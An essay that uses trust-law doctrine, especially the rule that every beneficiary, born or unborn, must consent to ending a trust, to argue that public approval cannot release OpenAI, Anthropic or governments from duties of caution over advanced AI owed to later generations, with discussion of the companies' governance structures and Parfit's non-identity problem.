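# Why consent by living beneficiaries cannot release a steward from duties to unborn beneficiaries

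## The trust rule that every beneficiary must consent

Trust law has long dealt with whether an agreement among all living beneficiaries to change a trust also binds beneficiaries who are not yet born. Advanced AI raises a version of this question, which is whether living people could waive caution on behalf of later generations if most of them wanted faster AI. A steward here is anyone who controls something on behalf of others, such as a company board or government that controls advanced AI. Such a steward might treat votes or opinion polls as permission for acceleration, which means developing or releasing more capable AI sooner than caution about its risks would advise. In a family trust, the equivalent permission from living beneficiaries fails if even one more beneficiary might still be born. This rule is law for trustees, but mostly an analogy for AI companies and governments.

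### What a trust is

A trust is an arrangement in which one person holds property or power and must use it for others. The settlor creates the trust and sets its terms, often in a will. The trustee holds the property and owes the duties, and the beneficiaries are the people for whom the trustee holds it. Take a grandmother who leaves £100,000 to her solicitor to spend on her grandson's schooling. She is the settlor, the solicitor is the trustee and the boy is the beneficiary. The solicitor's name is on the account, but the money is there for the boy. (Trusts for charitable purposes follow rules of their own.)

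A beneficiary's interest is vested if they already own it, even if payment comes later, and contingent if it depends on some future event. A small change in wording can determine which kind it is. The Alberta Law Reform Institute's *The Rule in Saunders v. Vautier*, a law reform research paper, contrasts a gift "to A $20,000 payable at 25" with a gift "to A at 25 $20,000". The first normally makes A the owner at once and delays only the payment, while the second normally requires A to reach 25 before owning anything.

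Someone with only a contingent interest is still a beneficiary. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute for American states, defines "beneficiary" to include people with present or future interests, vested or contingent, as the New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 111* shows. An unborn beneficiary is a person who does not yet exist but would be entitled under the trust if born, so their interest is contingent on their birth.

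### Daniel Vautier's East India stock

The rule on ending trusts early is named after *Saunders v. Vautier*, an 1841 case in the English High Court of Chancery. Richard Wright had left £2,000 of East India Company stock to trustees, who were to accumulate the dividends until his great-nephew, Daniel Wright Vautier, reached 25, and then transfer the whole fund to him. Vautier turned 21, then the age of majority, in March 1841. He was about to marry and wanted to go into business, so he asked for the stock four years early.

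The relatives who shared the rest of Wright's estate argued that Vautier owned nothing until he was 25, so if he died at 24 the stock would go to them. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, disagreed. Wright had told the trustees to separate the stock from the estate at once, he had given Vautier the income as well as the capital, and he had named nobody else to take the fund if Vautier died young. The stock therefore already belonged to Vautier and only its delivery was delayed, so the court ordered the transfer. As Wilde (2023) explains in *The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications*, if Vautier had died at 24, the stock would have passed under his own will or to his next of kin.

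Lord Cottenham accepted that Wright had meant his great-nephew, Vautier, to wait for the stock, but he did not enforce the delay. Counsel disputed whether anyone else had, or might come to have, a claim on it. Since no one did, Vautier was entitled to his property as an adult owner. Lord Langdale, who heard the case at an earlier stage, thought the point familiar. In the words Wilde quotes, a person with an "absolute indefeasible interest" may require payment as soon as he is competent to give a valid receipt.

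### The wider rule and its conditions

Lawyers have since built a much broader rule on this narrow decision. Beneficiaries who together own the whole benefit of a trust can end it and divide the property without the settlor's permission, whatever the settlor wrote. They can also agree, without that permission, on a variation, which is a change to who gets what or to the trustee's powers, though some lawyers doubt that they can impose new terms on an unwilling trustee.

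Three conditions apply:

- Every beneficiary must be identified.
- Every beneficiary must have full capacity, which means being adult and mentally able to make a binding decision. (Lawyers say "sui juris".)
- Every beneficiary must agree.

The rule requires consent even from beneficiaries who may never receive anything. In *Berry v Green* (1938), Lord Maugham told the House of Lords that the rule does not operate without the consent of "all the persons who have any present or contingent interest". Canadian law has the same requirement, and York University's *Buschau v Rogers Communication* (2007) describes the rule as needing consent from the holders of all actual and contingent interests. In the case it discusses, members of a pension plan tried to use the rule to end the pension trust and recover its surplus. In 2006 the Supreme Court of Canada arguably confined the rule, for pension trusts,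 to cases where it fits the plan's documents, the pensions legislation and social policy.

Beneficiaries with contingent interests can sometimes demand the trust property together. The Alberta Law Reform Institute gives the example of $30,000 held for A if he reaches 26, and otherwise for B. Neither can demand the money alone, because neither knows who will get it. Once both are adults they can demand it together, since one of them must be entitled to it. But settlors more often name A's children to take the money if A dies too soon, and A's actual or expected dependants are often the reason for delaying the gift. Some of the people whose consent is necessary are then young children or do not yet exist.

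### Ann's fund

Suppose a trustee holds £600,000, pays the income to Ann for life, and must divide the capital equally among her children when she dies. Ann has two, Ben and Clara, both adults. All three want the money now, so they agree to take £200,000 each, with Ann's share compensating her for the income she gives up, and ask the trustee to pay.

If Ben and Clara were the only children the trust could ever benefit, the trustee would have to comply. But the settlor left the capital to Ann's children without naming them, and Ann might have another. A third child would be entitled to £200,000 at Ann's death, leaving Ben and Clara with £200,000 each instead of £300,000. If the trustee pays everything out today, nothing will be left for that child. Ann, Ben and Clara are free to give away what is theirs, but £200,000 of the capital may turn out to belong to a third child.

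The living beneficiaries cannot leave £200,000 behind for a possible third child and take the rest. Beneficiaries can sometimes withdraw part of a fund, as Wilde notes, but only a part in which they own the whole benefit. No part of the capital here qualifies, because the terms set no maximum number of children. A fourth child would reduce each share to £150,000, and a fifth would reduce it to £120,000. The trust therefore continues while Ann might have more children, unless a judge consents on behalf of the unborn, as English courts have had the statutory power to do since 1958.

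Suppose instead that Ann can have no more children, so the family is complete, but Clara has changed her mind and wants the trust to continue. Consent fails again, this time because a living beneficiary refuses, and the agreement of the other two is not enough. In *Hoffman v. New England Trust Co* (1905), even three out of four was not enough. Three beneficiaries asked the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court to end a trust, and the fourth opposed them, along with the trustee. The court said that ending the trust in those circumstances would go further than it had ever gone, and that the testator had plainly wanted the trust to last until both of his nieces were dead.

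The trustee must refuse in both cases, but the family's options differ. Ben can argue with Clara, offer her a bigger share, or wait for her to change her mind, but nobody can do any of this with a child who has not been born. Finding more living supporters does not help either. If Ann had ten adult children, all in favour, the possible eleventh would block the plan just as the possible third did.

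By analogy only, people who oppose faster AI are in Clara's position, and later generations are in the possible child's. Wider democratic approval (support shown by votes, laws, elected governments or, more weakly, opinion polls) means fewer people are in Clara's position, but it doesn't provide consent from later generations.

### Do people who might become beneficiaries count?

Lawmakers in the Channel Islands drafted the rule more loosely. Statutes in Guernsey and Jersey let beneficiaries end a trust if all of them were in existence, identified and of full capacity, but did not say whether the group had to be closed to new members. Chambers' *Explaining updates to the Jersey trusts law* (2026) describes the Guernsey case *Rusnano Capital*, in which the trust had one existing beneficiary and an unused power to add others. The trustee argued that this power prevented termination, as it apparently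 would in England. In 2019 the Guernsey Court of Appeal held that "all the beneficiaries" meant all existing beneficiaries, so the unused power did not prevent termination.

Jersey has since moved back towards the English position. Under the States of Jersey's *Trusts (Jersey) Amendment Law 202-* (2025), in force since 20 March 2026, beneficiaries can no longer require a trust's termination "if there are any other persons who could become beneficiaries". They must instead seek a variation or go to court.

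The Guernsey ruling is weaker support for ignoring the unborn than it first appears. A stranger who might one day be added has no share until somebody chooses to add them, whereas Ann's third child would take a share automatically at birth. The Guernsey statute also requires all the beneficiaries to be in existence, and a trust for future children may not meet that condition. Jersey's new wording covers both the stranger and the child.

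### The stricter American rule

Most American states have a further obstacle that can stop beneficiaries even when they are all adults, identified and in agreement. It goes back to *Claflin v. Claflin*, an 1889 decision of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court with facts close to Vautier's. Wilbur Claflin left a third of the residue of his personal estate in trust for his son Adelbert, who was to receive $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the balance at 30. Adelbert collected the first payment and then sued for the rest before he was 25.

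The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court agreed that the whole interest belonged to Adelbert. In England that would have entitled him to the money at once. The court nevertheless refused him, because a testator may attach whatever restrictions he likes to his own property unless they break a rule of law or offend public policy, and the judges found neither problem here. They also thought the delay served a purpose, since he was less likely to squander money that the trustees still held. His father had not stopped him from selling his interest in the meantime, or his creditors from seizing it, but the court would still enforce the restrictions his father had imposed.

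In American trust law, a "material purpose" is roughly a specific aim that mattered to the settlor and that ending the trust early would defeat. A vague sense that the settlor would have disliked the change is normally not enough. According to the ACTEC Foundation's *Trust Modification* (2026), courts typically want evidence of a particular worry, such as doubts about a beneficiary's maturity or skill with money. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a court may approve a change that defeats a material purpose if the settlor and all the beneficiaries consent. If the settlor does not consent, the beneficiaries' unanimous request succeeds only if the change is consistent with every material purpose. Massachusetts has kept this test for ending trusts in its current statute, the Massachusetts General Court's *Modification or termination of non-charitable irrevocable trust by consent*.

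The purpose at stake may concern who controls the investments rather than who gets the money. In the *Flint* case of 2015, which the ACTEC Foundation also describes, a settlor had given his wife and daughter the income of a trust and left investment decisions to independent trustees alone. Decades later, the interested parties asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to let an adviser chosen by the family make those decisions. The court refused because the settlor had clearly wanted the independent trustee to keep control. Even if Ann's family could have no more children and Clara agreed again, an American judge would still ask why the settlor had kept the capital from them.

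### The case against letting beneficiaries overrule the settlor

Critics of the English rule think the judges in Adelbert Claflin's case were right. The Manitoba Law Reform Commission called the result in Vautier's case an "abrupt violation" of what the testator seemingly intended. Grant (2024), an Auckland barrister, imagines in *Saunders v Vautier is bad law and should be repealed* a parent who sets up a trust to feed and house a chronically ill child. Once adult, the child can end the trust and spend the money on drugs. Grant objects that New Zealand's Trusts Act 2019 directs trustees and courts to respect the settlor's purposes, but sections 121 and 122 let adult beneficiaries ignore those purposes if they all agree. He would adopt the American rule.

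The usual defence of the rule rests on ownership. Paul Matthews, whom Wilde quotes, argues that to give people property is to let them decide what happens to it, so a settlor who has given it away has no further say. Wilde doubts that ownership explains the cases. In a discretionary trust, where the trustee chooses which members of a group receive anything, no member owns any of the fund beforehand, but all of them together can end the trust. In the House of Lords in 1895, Lord Herschell remarked that the courts had at first "rather assumed than decided" the point, and he upheld the rule because it was too well settled to disturb.

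The outcome of this dispute makes little difference to the unborn beneficiary. The two sides disagree about whether beneficiaries may override the settlor's wishes, and neither argues that some beneficiaries may give away what belongs to another. If Matthews is right that the power comes from ownership, Ann, Ben and Clara have power only over what they own. If Wilde is right, people can hold a veto before they own anything. In one of his examples, a marriage settlement gave somebody a power to choose who would receive the property. The person who might be chosen had no share and no assurance of ever getting one, but the others could not end the trust unless that person joined them.

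## Establishing what kind of steward it is and whom it serves

Ann, Ben and Clara can each give up (in legal terms, "release") only their own claims against their trustee. So before asking whether the public has released a steward of advanced AI, a judge would need to know what the steward owes and to whom, which depends on what kind of steward it is.

| Steward | Who can sue | Who can give up the duty | Do later generations appear in the founding document? |
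|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee of a private trust | Any beneficiary, or someone a court appoints to speak for the unborn | Each beneficiary, for their own share | Often, in words such as "Ann's children" |
| Charity | A public official, and sometimes a trustee, a donor or someone with a special interest | No member of the public; a court can change the purpose within limits | Rarely by name, but the purpose usually has no end date |
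| Company | The company, or shareholders on its behalf | Shareholders, for many breaches | Rarely |
| Government | Citizens, if it breaks the law, but seldom for breach of trust | Lawmakers and voters, by changing the law | Sometimes: the framers of the US Constitution wrote of "our Posterity" |

The leading AI companies fit more than one of these rows. OpenAI is a charity that controls a company, and at Anthropic a trust chooses most of the company's board.

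### Who polices a charity

A charity serves a purpose, such as medical research or housing for the elderly. Ben can sue Ann's trustee because some of the money may be his, but a charity's money isn't held for particular people. The law therefore makes a public official responsible for policing charities, usually the attorney general, the government's senior lawyer.

American law lets a few other people sue as well. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers listed them in a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*): the charity's other trustees or their successors, the settlor, and anyone with a "special interest" in enforcing the trust. In California, only the attorney general could sue until 1964, when the state's Supreme Court also allowed suits by people such as a charity's own trustees. The court still wanted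 to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public. In 2005 a California court let a donor sue over a chair in cardiothoracic surgery that UCLA had failed to fill as the gift required.

An ordinary member of the public cannot sue to enforce a charity's duties, even if the charity exists to help people like them. They therefore have no claim they could release. However many people tell a charity to be less careful, none of them is giving up anything it owed them personally. Later generations are in the same position, because they cannot sue or consent either.

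### Does *Saunders v. Vautier* apply to charities?

Judges had been applying the rule in *Saunders v Vautier* to charities for more than a century when the English Court of Appeal remarked in 2018 that it was "hard to see how the rule can apply in the case of a charity". Wilde (2023), in *How far does the rule in Saunders v Vautier apply to charitable trusts?*, argues that only half of the rule applies. On this reading, a charity can skip a delay in payment, as Vautier did, but cannot override the trust's other terms at will, as the beneficiaries of a private trust can.

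The leading case is *Wharton v Masterman*, in which Lord Herschell defended the rule in 1895. A testator had left money to pay annuities and told his trustees to save any surplus income until the last annuitant died, when certain charities would take the whole fund. The House of Lords let the charities collect the surplus at once, since nobody else was entitled to it. Where no existing charity can demand immediate payment, Wilde thinks the attorney general probably can.

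Charities can also bargain over how much they receive. In *Tod v Barton* (2002), a man was due an annuity from his father's estate once he reached 65 or went blind, and the Royal Society of Chemistry was due the rest. They agreed that he would take a lump sum immediately and the society would get what was left, and the judge upheld the agreement.

But the rule does not let anyone replace the charitable purpose. English law allows that only under the cy-près doctrine, which lets a charity's money go to a different charitable purpose in circumstances that Parliament has defined. Wilde imagines that without that limit, a left-leaning attorney general could strip "elitist" charities to fund social justice, and a right-leaning successor could strip "woke" ones to pay down the national debt.

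Supporters of acceleration might still like the half of the rule that does apply, because it lets a charity ignore an instruction to wait. In *Wharton*, though, waiting did nothing for the charities. *Re Knapp* (1929) is closer to the problem of AI. A testator left money for almshouses for the aged poor of Scarborough and wanted the income saved for 21 years first. The judge held that the trustees were not strictly bound to save it, but he thought it desirable to keep saving until there was enough income to buy land and build. Once the testator's instruction had lost its force, the trustees had to consider whether waiting served the almshouses. By analogy, if caution makes advanced AI more likely to benefit people, it serves the steward's purpose, and a power to skip pointless delays is no reason to abandon caution.

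The testator in *Re Knapp* did not mention unborn people, but if Scarborough has those almshouses today, almost everyone living in them was born after the judge ruled. Charities routinely serve later generations without naming them.

### OpenAI and "all of humanity"

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its founders had thought a public charity was the best vehicle for their mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". By AGI the company means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty, such as a trustee's, is a duty to act loyally in someone else's interests.

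OpenAI did not define "humanity" in the Charter or mention later generations. Its other statements are no more specific. The programmer Simon Willison collected the mission statements from OpenAI's tax filings, and the 2016 version refers to benefiting "humanity as a whole". Ebrahim, in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, noticed that the filing released in November 2025 no longer included the word "safely". OpenAI's newer principles are vaguer than the Charter, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. OpenAI now offers suggestions to the whole industry instead of making commitments for itself.

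"All of humanity" is most naturally read as including later generations. OpenAI set no cut-off date, and it would be strange for a charity serving all of humanity to exclude everyone born after its founding, including today's ten-year-olds. The Charter also has a section on "long-term safety". Still, this is an inference. Officials and campaigners usually describe the people OpenAI serves as "the public", which more readily suggests people alive now. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which critics of OpenAI's restructuring sent to the attorneys general, is one example.

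### The conditions of the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI had planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Both officials cleared the revised plan in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under state law, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The California Department of Justice (2025) recorded in its agreement with OpenAI that the nonprofit's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". The agreement includes a specific promise to reduce risks to teenagers, but nothing about people not yet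 born.

Several of the conditions bear directly on acceleration:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's mission or control.

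The words "or any other interest" limit how the directors can use democratic approval. Suppose a poll found that most people wanted OpenAI to release a risky model early. The directors could use the poll as evidence about whether an early release would benefit humanity, but they could not treat the public's wish as a separate reason to accept the risk.

These conditions are not permanent. OpenAI and California's attorney general can end their agreement if both consent in writing, and the nonprofit's board decides whether to part with the shares that give it control. One commentator told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the deal to help it sell shares to the public. Living voters elect both attorneys general, so later generations have no vote over the officials best placed to protect them.

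Critics also dispute how much the conditions preserved. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* compares the old and new structures and lists oversight by the attorneys general as kept, but the nonprofit's governance of AGI, once developed, as lost.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million, and in 2024 he sued it for breach of charitable trust. He said he had donated on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and keep its technology open source. OpenAI replied that he had given the money for its general purposes, which does not create a trust. Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk could sue as a donor, and that a trial would decide whether his donations carried those conditions.

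In May 2026, the jury in Musk's suit against OpenAI deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported. The judge agreed and dismissed the claim. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a trust, or whether there was one, as the headline of Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* indicates. Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

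The case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a charity's duties, as the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* also points out. Even a victory for Musk might not have helped later generations much. His conditions concerned profit and openness, so winning would not have established that OpenAI owes anyone caution.

### Anthropic's trust without beneficiaries

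Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and, in Delaware, to its stockholders. The stockholders can sue, and they can forgive many breaches if they know the facts. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may also weigh the public's interests. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form does not make directors accountable to anyone besides stockholders.

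Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill part of this gap. The trust holds a special class of share that lets its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect some of the directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) puts the number at four of the seven. John Morley, who helped design the trust, has described the company's mission as developing and maintaining advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That wording does not name later generations either, but "long-term" makes them harder to exclude, because it would be odd to use the term for benefits that ended with the people now alive.

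Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is literally a trust, but it has no beneficiaries in the sense that Ann's children are. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which means that its trustees manage it to further an aim and not to benefit particular people. According to the essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, its designers gave the power to enforce it to the company and to groups of long-standing stockholders, but not to members of the public. The designers also don't call it a charitable trust, so we can't safely assume that an attorney general could intervene.

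Under the terms published in 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders can also amend the trust without the trustees' agreement. How this works today is unclear, because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that would let stockholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the unpublished agreement. Later that month the company filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders will hold a special share of their own, and that together with employees they can overrule the trust.

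Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust because whoever wrote its terms allowed it, just as the settlor of Ann's fund could have given her brother a power to cancel that trust. This power doesn't depend on *Saunders v. Vautier*, since the stockholders apparently need not be unanimous, and they need not be the people the trust is meant to help.

### The state as a fiduciary

Politicians often say they hold power in trust, and the legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent takes the idea literally. As *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes his work, a state's authority comes from its fiduciary relationship with its people, so it rests on what the state owes them and not on their consent. Fox-Decent and Evan Criddle have extended the theory to international law.

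A small child does not choose a guardian and could not do so. The guardian may still make decisions for the child, but only because someone has to look after the child's interests, and only for that purpose. Similarly, on this theory a state does not need its people to have chosen it, but it must act in their interests, and the arrangement must remain revocable.

If consent did not create the state's duty, it is hard to see why a majority's consent should cancel it. This helps the case for later generations only if the state owes the duty to them too. A guardian is responsible for a child who already exists, whereas a state has no power yet over people who do not exist. Revocation is also awkward, because only living people can do it.

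Sceptics reply that the fiduciary state is only a metaphor. A trustee has a fund, terms and a duty of loyalty to particular people. A government has no fund set aside for anyone, and it constantly taxes some citizens to help others, so loyalty to one can look like disloyalty to another. This last objection is weaker than it seems, because trustees also face conflicts between beneficiaries. Ann wants a high income now and her children want the capital to grow, and trust law requires the trustee to be fair to both.

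The sceptics' better argument is that courts rarely enforce such a duty. In *Tito v Waddell* (1977), people from Banaba, a Pacific island devastated by phosphate mining, argued that the British Crown was their trustee. The English judge held that when a government speaks of a trust, it may mean only a political obligation, which courts do not enforce. But in *Guerin v The Queen* (1984), Canada's Supreme Court held that the Crown had broken a fiduciary duty to the Musqueam, an Indigenous people, by leasing their land to a golf club on worse terms than they had accepted. So courts can treat a government as a fiduciary, but in *Guerin* an identifiable community had handed over a particular piece of land. A court would have to go much further to recognise a general duty to everyone, born and unborn, over how fast a country develops AI.

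### Where the rule is law and where it is only an argument

The requirement for every beneficiary's consent does not legally bind OpenAI, Anthropic or any government when they decide how fast to develop AI. There is still a moral argument that people can give up only what is owed to them, but it is stronger for some stewards than for others.

The case against release is strongest for OpenAI, because charity law binds the nonprofit to its purpose and no number of approving members of the public can release it. Later generations can therefore benefit from OpenAI's legal duties without the trust rule. The moral argument is needed only to read "all of humanity" as including them, which the law leaves open.

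Anthropic's stockholders can probably weaken or end the trust lawfully without the consent of future generations. A critic could fairly object that stockholders have no standing to give up, on other people's behalf, something the company has promised to humanity in the long term, but no court would have to act on that objection.

For governments, the argument depends almost entirely on moral and political theory. Someone who rejects Fox-Decent's account can still think a government should protect later generations, but would need a different reason.

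## Deciding whether people not yet born are owed anything

Reading "all of humanity" to include later generations helps them only if a steward can owe something to people who do not yet exist. Trust lawyers seldom argue about this, since a settlor can leave money to grandchildren not yet conceived and the trustee must look after it for them. Philosophers argue about it a great deal, and some of their objections limit how far the trust rule can guide a steward of advanced AI.

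### Gifts to whoever arrives

A gift to "my grandchildren" is a class gift: the settlor describes the people who will benefit instead of naming them. The class stays open until no new members can join, and then it closes. Ann's fund is a class gift, and its class stays open until she dies. A third child would have a claim only from birth.

The trustee's duty starts earlier, when the trust does. In Arizona, a statute requires the trustee to be fair to both Ann and her children (Arizona Legislature, *14-10803. Impartiality*). CALI's *Duty of Impartiality*, a law school text, explains that in practice this means earning a reasonable income while preserving the property for those who receive it later.

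Impartiality protects the living as well as the unborn. A trustee would be treating Ann unfairly if he kept all of her money in vacant land that paid her nothing but might one day make her children rich. By analogy, a steward of AI who owed caution to later generations would still have to consider how delay harms the living, such as patients who die before AI finds a treatment for them.

### The couple aged seventy

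English judges once treated the birth of another child as possible even when it was very unlikely. *Jee v. Audley*, decided in 1787, concerned £1,000 that Edward Audley had left in his will to provide an income for his wife. After her death the money was to go to his niece, Mary Hall, and her descendants. If that line died out, it was to go to the daughters "then living" of his relatives John and Elizabeth Jee. The Jees' four daughters asked the court to secure the money for them in case Mary Hall, who was unmarried and about 40, left no children.

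Their difficulty was the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a settlor can leave it uncertain who will own something. A future gift was void unless it was certain to take effect, if at all, within about 21 years of the death of somebody alive when the will came into force. Counsel for the daughters argued that the Jees, at 70, would have no more children. The judge, Sir Lloyd Kenyon, refused to assume this because he thought it "a very dangerous experiment" to let courts guess who was past having children. The Jees might have a fifth daughter, who might inherit if Mary Hall's line died out long after everyone alive at Audley's death had died. Because this could happen in theory, the whole gift failed and the four living daughters got nothing.

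Notes published with *Jee v. Audley* report that a legal historian later checked the family records and found that the Jees had died in 1777 and 1779 without having another child. A fifth daughter was therefore impossible by the time Kenyon ruled. Knowing this would not have changed his ruling, because he judged the gift as it stood when Audley made it and declined to consider later events.

The case shows how seriously courts took people who might never exist, but it is poor evidence that the courts were protecting those people. Kenyon was enforcing a limit on how long the dead can tie up property, and a fifth daughter would have lost the gift along with her sisters.

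### When trustees may ignore a possible child

Judges were less strict when a trustee only needed to know whether it was safe to pay. In *Re Pettifor's Will Trusts* (1966), trustees held half of a fund for a 78-year-old woman for life and then for three people, who would have to share it with any further children she had. The trustees asked the court to approve a variation excluding any future child. Mr Justice Pennycuick told them they did not need one, because the 1958 statute did not deal with impossible events. Trustees could safely assume that a woman of 70 would have no more children, and courts normally allowed the same assumption once a woman reached her middle or late fifties.

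Medicine has since complicated this. In *Sally West & Anor v Elizabeth Ann Bullivant* (2026), the High Court dealt in April 2026 with a family trust much like Ann's. Elizabeth Bullivant was entitled to the income for life, and her children to the capital afterwards. She had given up her right to the income so that her four daughters could have the money early, and the trustees passed them £3.39 million between 2012 and 2021. But giving up the income did not close the class of children entitled to the capital, so a fifth child could in theory still claim a share.

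To assist the judge, the trustees' barrister set out the case against his own clients. He noted that newspapers had reported women in their seventies giving birth with donated eggs, and that a 2017 ruling on human rights had let adopted children share in a gift that older legislation would have denied them. The judge answered that Mrs Bullivant had undergone a hysterectomy in 1984 and had never thought of adopting. If a grandchild ever needed her care, he reasoned, a court would choose an arrangement less drastic than adoption. He found it "virtually certain" that she would have no more children and treated the class as closed.

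Frozen embryos may complicate matters further. *The Dead Hand and Frozen Lives* (2026), a law review article, is about *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine*, in which the Supreme Court of Alabama held that frozen embryos are "children" under a wrongful death statute. If courts extended that reasoning, a frozen embryo might count as a beneficiary under a will.

Under *Pettifor*, trustees may ignore a child whose birth is practically impossible. This gives a steward little support for ignoring later generations, since more than 100 million babies are born every year. Nobody knows who will be alive in 2150 or how many people there will be, but trustees of an open class never know this about its future members either. The existence of later generations is in doubt only if humanity may die out first.

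None of this proves that later generations have a moral claim. Ann's third child would have a claim because the owner of £600,000 chose to leave it to all of Ann's children. Nobody owned the future in that way and left it to the people who will live in it. The moral argument for owing them something must overcome three objections.

### Can someone who does not exist have a right?

In *Democracy and Future Generations*, on the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA, the political philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy argues that people alive now have a duty not to do things that will violate the rights future people will have once they are born. He accepts that people who do not exist have no interests, property or rights, but he does not think this means nobody can owe them anything.

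Suppose a builder knowingly pours bad concrete into the foundations of a primary school, and ten years later the building collapses on a class of six-year-olds. None of them existed when he poured it, but he would still find it hard to argue that he had not wronged them. His duty applied on the day he poured the concrete, though it depended on children coming to use the school. If the town had closed the school before it collapsed, he would have been reckless but would not have wronged any pupil.

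A subtler version of the objection grants that later people will have rights, but only to whatever is left when they arrive. *Governing the Rule Space* (Uricchio and Scagliola, 2026) reports this as one side of a basic dispute about future generations; the other view is that their rights can be enforced now. If the objection were correct, Ann's trustee could escape a third child's claim by emptying the fund before the birth. Trust law does not allow this, because a trustee who wrongly pays out a fund must normally restore it. The objection also does not fit the children in the school, who had a right not to be crushed by the builder's earlier work, rather than a right to a share of something.

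### Parfit's non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a harder objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Which people exist depends on who has children with whom, and when. If a couple conceives a month later, they will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Any policy large enough to change people's jobs, homes and relationships will therefore change who is born.

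Suppose a government can allow the release of a very capable AI system this year, or wait five years while researchers make it safer. Early release changes which industries grow, where people move and whom they meet. After a few generations, almost nobody alive would have existed if the government had waited. Suppose too that early release goes badly, though humanity survives. By 2150 a small group controls the most powerful systems, ordinary people have little say in how they live, and many die younger than the people who would have lived under the slower policy.

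Mira is born into this world, and her life is still worth living. If the government had waited, she would never have existed, so waiting would not have given her a better life. Other people would have lived in the better world. If a policy wrongs only those it makes worse off, early release has not wronged Mira or anybody else born in 2150.

The problem applies to most of the people usually meant by "later generations", but not to everyone. Babies and toddlers alive when the government decides will exist under either policy, so early release can make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The problem also does not justify creating lives so bad that they are not worth living.

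Parfit thought that a choice like this was still wrong. He suggested comparing outcomes instead of people. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead. This seems right about 2150, although AI policy would surely change the number of people too, and Parfit never found a principle that satisfied him for cases where the number changes. His suggestion also doesn't support the trust analogy, because it implies that the government has made the world worse without wronging anyone in particular, so nobody holds a claim that only they could release. The steward has a strong reason for caution, but other strong reasons might outweigh it.

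Other replies would give Mira a complaint of her own. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) reports that many political philosophers think people at least owe it to their successors not to bring them into lives below some minimum standard, or into conditions that will violate their rights. Mira could then object to living under rulers she cannot remove, even though she had no chance of a freer life. But she could demand only the minimum, whereas Ann's third child could demand an equal share because the settlor specified one.

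The reply closest to trust law is that the duty is owed to people under a description, such as "whoever lives in 2150", and not to particular individuals. González-Ricoy mentions this as a possible solution, and a class gift works the same way. Suppose Ann's trustee wrongly pays out the whole fund. Ann spends her £200,000 on moving to Lisbon, meets someone there and has a son, Dan, who would not have existed if the trustee had obeyed the trust. When Ann dies, Dan asks for his third of the capital. The trustee could hardly answer that Dan should be grateful for the breach, because the trust gave each of Ann's children a share and Dan has not received his.

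A critic could say that Dan wins only because the settlor's words fixed what he was due, so nobody has to ask whether he is better or worse off. People disagree about what Mira is due, and calling her "whoever lives in 2150" doesn't settle it. This seems a fair limit on the argument. Dan's case shows that someone can have a valid complaint about the act that led to their existence, but not what AI companies and governments owe Mira, which might be anything from bare safety to a world as good as ours.

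One unorthodox reply would damage the trust analogy. In *Eigenism* (2026), a paper on ethics for humans and AI, the future matters because it continues "our own pattern", whether or not a particular victim can be found. But the trust rule works only because Ann and her third child are different people. If Mira is in some sense a continuation of us, harming her begins to look like harming ourselves, and people are generally allowed to take risks with their own lives.

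### Would later people waive their complaint?

Even if Mira has a complaint, she might not want to make it. Parfit imagined a society that adopts a risky energy policy and buries nuclear waste where no earthquake is likely for centuries. An earthquake eventually releases radiation that kills thousands of people. The victims seem to have had a right not to die like this. But they would never have lived under a safer policy, and if they knew this and valued their lives, they might not regret the choice and might waive their right. Parfit concluded that rights could not fully explain what was wrong with the policy.

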